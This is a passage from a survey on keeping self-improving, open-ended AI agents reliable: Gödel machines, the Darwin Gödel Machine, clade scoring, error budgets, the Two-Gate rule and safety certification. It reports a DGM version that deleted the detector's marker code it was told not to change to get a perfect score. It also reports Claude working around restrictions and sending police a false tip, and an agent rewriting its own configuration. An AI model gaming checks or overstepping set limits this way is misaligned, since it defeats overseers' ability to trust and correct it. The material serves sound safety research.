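Wang and colleagues ran two systems based on the small model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them through reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using a method designed to get past a model's refusals. In the first system, the answers' average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the agents gave fewer correct answers on a test of truthfulness. The second system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

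These results are consistent with the claim but are weak evidence about the effect of isolation, because the experiments did not include a system that received outside correction. The first system was also far from safe at the start. As in the memory and workflow experiments, the agents' feedback came from tasks that did not measure safety, so poor feedback could explain the decline without any general law.

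The paper also describes conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent there invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrines for it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shared hallucination, but it is hard to distinguish from role-play. Another of their examples begins with a user's post urging AIs to overthrow humanity, so the site may not be isolated from people.

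Wang and colleagues argue that agents become unsafe largely because they lose rare outputs, and recommend a higher sampling temperature and some outside data to maintain variety. In this account, novelty helps keep agents safe, which is almost the opposite of its role in the argument against inventive agents. A higher temperature would also make rare unsafe outputs more common, so agents would still need a good checker.

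*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether an agent can stay safe over many cycles without any human input. Stored standards may be enough while the agent's situation is familiar. But an agent that invents new tools will eventually face choices its designers did not foresee, and if the original standards don't settle them, an isolated agent has no way to find out what people would want. A more inventive agent will probably need that outside information sooner.

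## Deciding which self-made changes to keep

An agent that introduces an undetected fault in 1% of its changes has only a 37% chance of being free of such faults after 100 changes. A builder can lower the fault rate by setting a stricter standard for keeping a change. The strictest proposed standard is mathematical proof.

### Changing only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in *Goedel Machines* (2003). According to a later overview, *2006* (2007), the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and what its builders know about its environment. It also has a utility function, a formula for what it should achieve, such as its total expected future reward. A program called the proof searcher works through possible rewrites, each paired with a possible proof that the rewrite would increase utility. The machine rewrites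 itself only when it finds a valid proof.

The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If the axioms are true, the machine is therefore very reliable at keeping its goals.

In practice, such proofs are rarely available. Suppose a coding agent considers giving itself a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how a language model with billions of weights will use it on tasks the agent has not yet seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and call it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the obstacle more specifically in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. A proof can allow for chance, but it requires a sufficiently accurate mathematical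 model of the agent and its environment. Without one, the Gödel machine rejects good changes along with bad ones, so it keeps its guarantee but loses almost all innovation.

As Ren and colleagues describe it, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s let a learner change itself first, then undid changes that did not speed up its long-term reward. Current systems also rely on trials instead of proofs.

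### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own program and tests the result on programming tasks. It begins with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a parent from its archive of earlier versions. High-scoring versions are more likely to become parents, and so are versions with few working children. Every version in the archive has some chance.
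2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two attempts another 140.
4. The DGM stores the new version if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low. It discards the others.

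Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, which took about two weeks, and for 80 rounds on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. With the underlying language models unchanged, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot.

One of the DGM's most productive changes was fairly ordinary. Like SICA, the self-improving coding agent described at the start, it replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that edits only part of a file.

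Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot figures in this table come from the 50 tasks used during the search, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
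| No archive, always modifies the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system hardly improved without an archive. Self-improvement added less than the archive did, since the first agent could reach 39% on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly modifying other versions. Luck probably doesn't explain the differences on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

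A version that scores highest among dozens has usually been somewhat lucky on the tasks used to choose it, so its score is less certain. On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had also lost its value as a test, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The comparison between versions of the agent is still informative, because every version used the same language model and faced the same faulty tests. The best version also did better than the first agent when Zhang and colleagues gave both a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, its success rate was 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

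### Storing a version without relying on it

Only 51.3% of the versions that the DGM produced on SWE-bench Verified could still edit code, the ability it most needed. The failed versions did no lasting damage because the DGM had made each change to a copy, and the final agent was far better than the first.

An archive lets an agent store a new version of itself without relying on it. An agent without an archive has to make both decisions together. A weak version in the archive is not used for users' work. It can only become the parent of new versions, which have to pass their own tests. When the search ends, the builder uses the version with the best results.

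Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but each had later descendants that outperformed all their predecessors. A rule that rejected every drop in performance would have discarded both versions, ending the line that led to the best agent.

The preference for parents with few children helps weak versions get selected. In a simplified example, a version's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. A version with a score of 50% and four children has a weight of 0.10, while a version with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of 0.30, so the weaker version is three times as likely to be the next parent.

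Exploration of this kind takes a lot of computing. The DGM runs many of its tests on versions that never lead to a better agent, and two weeks is too long for someone who needs a better agent right away. The archive also protects the builder only if bad versions get low scores.

### A perfect score without a solution

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to stop its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from falsely reporting that it had used a tool, but the best-scoring version cheated. The model sometimes made these false reports when its input was very long. It might write that it had run six tests and that all had passed, when it had run none.

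The researchers detected pretended tool use with special markers that the agent's program added to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in text written by the language model, the model must have been imitating a record. A version of the agent could score up to 2 points, and full marks required real tool use throughout and no detected imitation.

After 150 rounds, one version had legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the records and tried methods such as deleting reports of tools the agent had not used. Another version reached 2.0 after only two changes, but it did so by removing the code that added the markers, which its instructions said not to change. The detector then had nothing to find, even though the model could still pretend to use tools.

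Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. They had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and report that such cases were more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding a checker therefore helps but is not enough, since this agent could still edit the records that the detector depended on.

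An archive makes no difference here. If the builder chooses the version with the highest score, the search delivers the dishonest one.

### Judging a version by its descendants

Even an honest score can be a poor guide to which version should be the next parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a version's own score was only weakly related to how good its descendants turned out to be. Their system instead scores a version by the results of its whole clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

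clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose version A solves 14 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 9 and 7. Version B solves 10 of 20, but its two children solve 13 each. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its children) has solved 30 of 60 tasks, while B's has solved 36, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to continue from B. On the two benchmarks from the DGM experiments, clade scores had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.78 with long-term improvement, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that two earlier systems used.

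The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides after every test whether to test an existing version again or create a new one. The DGM gives each new version a whole batch of tests, even if it fails the first nine tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7%, the DGM's scored 53.3%, and SICA's scored 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half as much computing time as a rival. The comparison is somewhat uneven because repeated errors stopped SICA after it had used 45% of its budget.

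The system chooses the final agent using a pessimistic estimate of how good each version is, based on its results. With a 5% level of pessimism, a version that solved all of 3 tasks gets a value of about 0.47, and one that solved 42 of 60 gets about 0.60, so the system chooses the second. It can therefore take risks when choosing parents without taking the same risks when choosing the agent that people will use.

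Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's future would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs take no time. The real system can only estimate a clade's future, and a new version has no descendants whose results could inform the estimate. An idea that needs several more changes before it becomes useful can still be passed over if the first few tests go badly.

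### Making the improver editable

Both systems can change the agent's code, but people wrote the rules of the search. In the DGM, people also wrote the procedure that turns test results into an instruction for the next change. The DGM gets better at improving itself mainly because editing its own program is a coding task. An agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing its program.

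*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, people still set the rules for choosing parents and for testing.

One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Another was to write a reward function, a formula used in training, for a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores over five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

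| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The advantage over the hand-adapted DGM could be chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. The scores of zero exaggerate how bad those systems were at judging papers. The first agent failed because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning the format.

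Some of the hyperagents' inventions made them more dependable. They wrote a program that tracked scores across versions and a memory that stored conclusions about what had worked. In one run, a memory entry recorded that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. The entry attributed this to an overcorrection, and the agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejecting papers. The agents in the previous section that kept untested notes did worse on shuffled tasks. Here, later scores revealed the mistake.

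Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this skill carried over to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. With 50 attempts, meta agents from earlier runs produced graders with a median score of 0.63, while the original meta agent produced nothing useful. When the meta agents could also keep changing, experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 after 200 attempts and new ones reached 0.61. The earlier experience saved time but did not clearly improve the final result.

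The researchers kept the testing rules fixed so that the agents couldn't rewrite them, although the agents could still exploit weaknesses in the training score. This also ruled out any better rules that the agents might have invented. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of agents to design optimisation programs. They test each candidate briefly during the search, then train and test the final program for longer.

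### When a series of tests lets errors through

None of these systems limits the chance that a change it keeps is useless. An ordinary statistical test does this for one change, but an agent that tests 100 useless changes at the 5% level will accept about five of them and has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses part of this problem with a method for improving a policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions. The user sets a minimum performance and an error rate, such as 5%. The method then proposes a new policy whose chance of performing below the minimum is at most the error rate.

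The method uses a fifth of the available data to search for one promising candidate and the rest to test it. It tests only one candidate because testing two on the same data would give two chances of a mistake. If the candidate fails, the method returns "no solution found" and the agent keeps its old policy.

Thomas and colleagues use records of the old policy to estimate how well the candidate would do, without having to run it. If the candidate would have been twice as likely as the old policy to take a recorded series of actions, the result of that series counts twice. This protects users from bad experiments, but it underestimates candidates that rely on new actions, because actions the old policy never took don't appear in the records.

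The method also needs more data than ordinary learning. The version with the fewest assumptions was so conservative that it made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials at any amount of data tested, although its limit allowed an error rate of up to 5%.

The guarantee weakens with each round. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting a bad policy over any number of rounds was at most twice the error rate. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to the number of rounds times the error rate. At an error rate of 5% per round, the upper limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty.

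### A shared error budget

An agent can keep the total risk down by dividing one error budget among all its tests. Conservative bandits ration lost reward in a similar way, but here the agent rations the chance of a mistake. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine can, for example, give test number *k* the error rate

α*ₖ* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)),

where δ is the total budget. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. The chance that the agent ever keeps a change that doesn't help is then at most 5%. Failed tests also use up their share, and every test needs fresh evidence.

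Wu and colleagues compared several rules on a program that calculates integrals by dividing each range into intervals. Each proposed change altered the number of intervals. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 changes each and measured how many of 36 integrals the program calculated to within 0.001.

| Rule for keeping a change | Runs that kept a change that didn't help | Integrals right at the end | Comparisons per run |
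|---|---|---|---|
| Better in 8 quick comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also passes a test at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a test with a shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The quick rule kept a harmful change in three quarters of the runs, but the final result was only about two points worse. Later changes could probably reverse the harm. For a program this easy to repair, avoiding errors took about nine times as many comparisons and improved the result only slightly. A builder would judge this tradeoff differently if one bad change could delete a customer's files.

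A shared budget also rejects more good changes. In simulations that mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes, it reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were keeping changes that had no effect. In one setting, the agent kept 5.03 helpful changes per run instead of 5.36 and used about 20% more comparisons. The budget reduces the chance of passing most for small improvements. One small gain had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance when it was tenth in line.

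Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.7 points on development images and by 11.9 points in the confirmation test, so the system kept it. The second raised development accuracy by 0.43 points, but the gain disappeared in a confirmation test with 25,000 comparisons, so the system rejected it. A rule that keeps any change that scores higher in development would have accepted it.

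An agent that collects a fixed amount of evidence per test will eventually stop changing. Suppose each test consists of 20 comparisons between the old and new versions, with no ties. If the two are equally good, the new one wins all 20 about once in a million tests. From test 229 onwards, the formula allows an error rate smaller than this chance, so even a change that wins every comparison fails the test. The agent can then keep changing only if it collects more evidence per test, because starting a new budget would cancel the lifetime guarantee.

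A looser standard can let small losses add up. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical prediction models in which each update only has to be not much worse than the version before it. If each update loses half a percentage point, twenty updates lose ten points, though no single update looks alarming.

### When an agent becomes too flexible to learn

A change that makes an agent more flexible can also harm it. The change may improve the agent's results on the data it has while making those results a worse guide to how it will do on new cases. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

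Their example is an agent that sorts numbers into two classes with a polynomial. Each time it raises the polynomial's degree, the curve can bend once more and fits the training examples at least as well as before. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

The VC dimension, a standard measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can fit no matter how they are labeled. For polynomials of degree *d*, it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, has a fixed limit. Without a limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for every possible source of data.

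The theorem concerns the worst case, and large neural networks often work well on new data even though their capacity is too high for such guarantees. The proof that an agent will run out of control also assumes that its utility function rewards extra capacity. But the same pattern can occur in a coding agent that keeps adding tools, memories and planning steps until it passes a fixed set of tests.

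Wang and colleagues propose a Two-Gate rule. An agent keeps a change only if the new version

- makes fewer errors on held-out data, by a margin of at least 2ε + τ;
- stays within a family of rules whose capacity is at most *K*, which the builder fixes before looking at the held-out data.

Here τ is the real improvement the builder requires, and ε allows for luck. Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of held-out examples and δ is the accepted chance of a misleading sample. With high probability, every change that passes reduces the true error rate by at least τ. Because ε covers every rule in the family at once, the agent can reuse the same held-out data for any number of tests without dividing an error budget among them.

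The margin can be very large. With 10,000 held-out examples, *K* = 20, δ = 5%, τ = 1 percentage point and a constant of 1, a change must reduce measured errors by about 10.6 points. An agent that starts with an error rate of 40% could keep at most three such changes. Raising *K* to 100 would let it consider more unusual ideas, but the margin would rise to about 21 points. Allowing unusual ideas while still accepting small improvements requires far more data, since halving ε takes four times as many examples. It is also unclear how to calculate *K* for an agent built on a language model.

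*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety training. If an agent's capacity grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise. The agent could learn to refuse the harmful requests in its training examples but still accept similar ones.

Both the Two-Gate rule and the shared budget fail if the agent can edit the program that enforces them. An agent that seeks higher scores may have a reason to weaken a gate that keeps rejecting its changes. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the limit on capacity, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that the agent can't rewrite. The builder would also have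 to protect the records that the evaluator reads, since the DGM got its perfect score by changing those.

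## Why open-ended search is hard to predict and control

To use the Two-Gate rule or a shared error budget, a builder has to decide beforehand what counts as an improvement. But open-ended search has no fixed final objective, so there may be no score that measures what the builder wants. The usual model for open-ended search is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years without aiming at any of them. Some researchers want AI systems to invent in the same way. Reliability is a particular worry because unpredictability is part of what makes a search open-ended.

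### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term relative to an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

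- Novelty: for all *t* < *T*, there is a later product *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a product further ahead that is harder to predict.
- Learnability: for all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. The more the observer has seen, the easier any given later product is to predict.

One example is a research student who reads another laboratory's papers in order and tries to predict the later ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that the student's error in predicting paper *T* after reading *t* papers is *T* − *t*. After ten papers, the error is 1 for the eleventh paper and 10 for the twentieth, so papers further ahead are harder to predict. After fifteen papers, the error for the twentieth has fallen to 5.

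A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because once a viewer has learned that it is noise, there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it can keep surprising the viewer, but it is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that learned to beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended for experts. Experts could learn from its play, but further training kept producing versions that beat them. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo's games.

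An open-ended system can still be reliable. AlphaGo's moves were hard for experts to predict, but it was easy to predict that it would win. The observer chooses what ℓ measures, so an agent can count as open-ended because its designs keep surprising people, even if it is quite predictable whether those designs will work.

The student in the example also has an error of only 1 for the next paper, however many came before. A supervisor who reviews every product as it appears may therefore do well even if nobody could have predicted the hundredth product from the first ten. But the supervisor has to keep up with the products, and Hughes and colleagues warn that these may become too complex for people to understand, and then people can no longer supervise the system properly. The system would also stop being open-ended for them, since they could no longer learn from it.

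### Safety judgements that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that nobody can establish the safety of such a system once and for all. They add a harm function to the definition. If *h*(*A*) is the harm that product *A* would do and *M*ₜ is what the observer has learned by time *t*, the estimated risk of a later product is

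*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ].

The observer accepts a product if this risk is at most ε. In this framework, safety certification fails if one future product has a risk of at most ε but a later one has a risk above ε.

Besides open-endedness, this failure requires that the search can reach harmful products and eventually does. A system that writes ever more surprising piano music, none of which could hurt anyone, can satisfy both conditions forever while *h* stays at zero, so certification never fails. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their claim about alignment with human values, which they call "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". The assumption that the search will reach harmful products is plausible for their example, a system that makes scientific discoveries, some of which might help people to build biological weapons.

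The formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the observer judges a future product safe and it turns out to be harmful. Both risk estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so the formula covers only cases where the observer can already tell that the later product is too risky.

Suppose a reviewer tests 100 of an agent's tools and finds none harmful. If 3% or more of such tools were harmful, the reviewer would have found at least one at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence about similar tools, but an open-ended search will go on to produce tools unlike the ones tested. Those later tools aren't necessarily dangerous, but the earlier tests are no longer a reason to think they are safe.

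A safety judgement can also stop being valid when nothing unusual has happened. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that the same content may be harmless in a single conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and even more unsafe as part of a tool. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* adds that updates which are safe one at a time may be unsafe together. For example, one update might let an agent read customer records and another might let it send email, which are both ordinary features but together allow the agent to leak the records.

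Two incidents that Sheth and colleagues describe are better explained by changes to an agent's instructions than by novelty. In one, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's email after an automatic process shortened its working record and dropped an instruction to ask first. An agent that never tried anything new could have made the same mistake. In the other, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This is a good reason to repeat safety tests after an agent changes itself, whether or not the change was inventive.

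### What the designer wants and what the agents want

Even if someone notices that an open-ended search is going wrong, it may not be clear how to correct it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which its aims can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, which normally includes that nobody gets hurt.
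- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the agents that come out of the search pursue for themselves.

In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. The translation can still be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. The designer has less control because changing those conditions may affect what the search produces in unforeseeable ways.

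Their main example is evolution, which they analyse as if its designer had wanted to create beneficial general intelligence. The only explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans evolved incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, which used to help them do both. Now people use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

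Ecoffet and colleagues also see value in people's divergence from evolution's objective. Because people are not bound to maximise their number of descendants, they can question their desires and pursue justice, love or knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute nearly everything of moral worth to this freedom. They contrast it with the usual aim in AI safety of tying an agent closely to the right objective, and note that a powerful agent tied to a slightly wrong one could do enormous damage. An agent that could outgrow a bad objective might be safer.

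Evolution is a less reassuring example from the designer's side. People approve of the values they ended up with, but they use those same values to judge. A designer who had wanted as many descendants as possible would think the search had failed. An AI agent might approve of its own changed goals in the same way. Evolution is therefore good evidence that agents' incentives can differ from what a search rewards, but it gives little reason to expect that the designer will like the result.

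It is also unclear how predictable such outcomes are. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again, human-level intelligence would probably not appear. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on how repeatable evolution is. Unlike evolution on Earth, a computer search can run many times. If its products had similar safety problems each time, designers could plan for those problems even if they couldn't predict any particular product.

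Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. Central control would probably slow progress badly, but complete freedom could spread discoveries such as better biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues say it is unclear how to get the most benefit with the least risk.

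A builder can combine parts of these two extremes, for example by keeping an archive that is open to the search but not to users. This works less well when the dangerous product is knowledge, because closing the archive doesn't make people forget a weapon recipe they have already read.

### Whether any limit survives deep change

Some writers on AI alignment forums make a stronger claim, which concerns minds much more capable than current agents. It runs roughly as follows:

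1. A highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge.
2. Deep new knowledge changes the concepts and methods that the mind thinks with, as well as adding facts.
3. A mind with strong goals will rework any part of itself that doesn't serve them.
4. Only properties that something actively preserves will therefore last.

Suppose an agent has a rule against deceiving people and later comes to understand deception differently. The rule's wording may stay the same while the cases it covers change. A builder who wants the rule to last has to know what will keep its meaning from changing.

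tsvibt (2023), a writer on the Alignment Forum, argues that it would be hard to switch off a mind's creativity once the mind is capable enough and keep using what it has already learned. Current AI systems get most of their new abilities from training, which developers can stop. A much stronger mind would have to develop its own ways of learning, and these would be part of how it does everyday work. Early scribes, for example, had to record particular words with the symbols they had. Their small practical solutions gradually became new writing systems, with no clear line between using the old symbols and inventing new ones.

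A commenter replied that current neural networks already do a lot of reasoning and then discard it, so working without accumulating changes may not be so difficult. tsvibt answered that people do something crucial to their intelligence that language models don't, even when the models perform the same task well. Neither of them had a test that could settle this. Agents that save notes and tools are somewhat closer to the kind of mind tsvibt describes, but their builders can still delete those notes and tools.

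The third step is the weakest. Rebuilding basic parts of a mind takes effort and risks breaking skills that depend on them, so a capable agent has reasons to leave much of itself alone. An agent with strong goals also has a reason to protect them, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would protect its utility function. Deep change therefore doesn't have to destroy an agent's goals. But the claim is right that there is a gap in any plan that gives an agent a limit and simply assumes the limit will stay in place.

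### Limits outside the agent

Some properties last whether or not the agent preserves them, because a process that changes can run inside one that doesn't. FunSearch produced millions of different programs, but its evaluator stayed the same. An agent running on a computer with no network connection can't send email, however much it has changed its own code.

The rules for reusing old versions can also be set outside the agent. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* compared the same archive under different rules for which versions could be reused. Unsafe reuse could arise without an attacker or malicious instruction, but the selection rule then determined whether the fault stayed active. This suggests that a builder can control some consequences of a change without controlling the change itself.

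An outer process has drawbacks, however. Restoring an earlier version of the agent removes useful discoveries along with faults. An agent confined to a sealed environment is of little use for many jobs, but once it has access to real websites or customers, the builder depends partly on the agent to stop when it reaches a limit.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its model Claude, some involving real websites run by US government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site's records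 marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

In these cases, resourcefulness made the agents unreliable. An unexpected workaround is welcome when the obstacle is a software bug, but not when it is a limit that someone set on purpose. The cases provide much less evidence about novelty-seeking. According to Anthropic, the problem was usually too much determination to finish a task, and an agent can get around a restriction by familiar means. A collection of incidents also can't show whether a more inventive model would have caused more of them.

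### Searching for faults

Jeff Clune, one of the three researchers who described the tension between creativity and control, has since co-founded a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he accepts that open-ended algorithms bring unique risks because they are creative and can surprise people. He thinks the possible benefits, such as cures for diseases, outweigh the risks, and that someone will build self-improving AI in any case. His reasons support working on the technology, but they don't show whether invention and reliability conflict.

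Clune also points out that open-ended methods can search for an AI system's faults, which its developers can then repair. For example, Rainbow Teaming generates many different prompts that might make a model misbehave. A strange prompt that reveals nothing wastes some computing time, but a more inventive search can lead to fewer errors by revealing faults before users encounter them.

*OpenART* (2026) applies this idea to agents. It keeps the task and the safety rules fixed and searches only over changes to the environment the agent sees. Its collection contains more than 10,000 scenarios in 50 fields. Changing the environment gave a larger advantage in more complex scenarios. Some unsafe effects became visible only late in a long interaction, so a short test would have missed them.

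In Go, an AI system's ordinary success hid a fault in its play. Hughes and colleagues mention that researchers searched for strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and found some that were simple enough for amateurs to learn. AlphaZero's long series of discoveries had not included them. A search for faults can also miss some, so finding none doesn't prove that an agent is safe. An attacker could use the same search to find faults and exploit them. If the agent keeps changing after its developers repair the faults they found, they have to keep searching.
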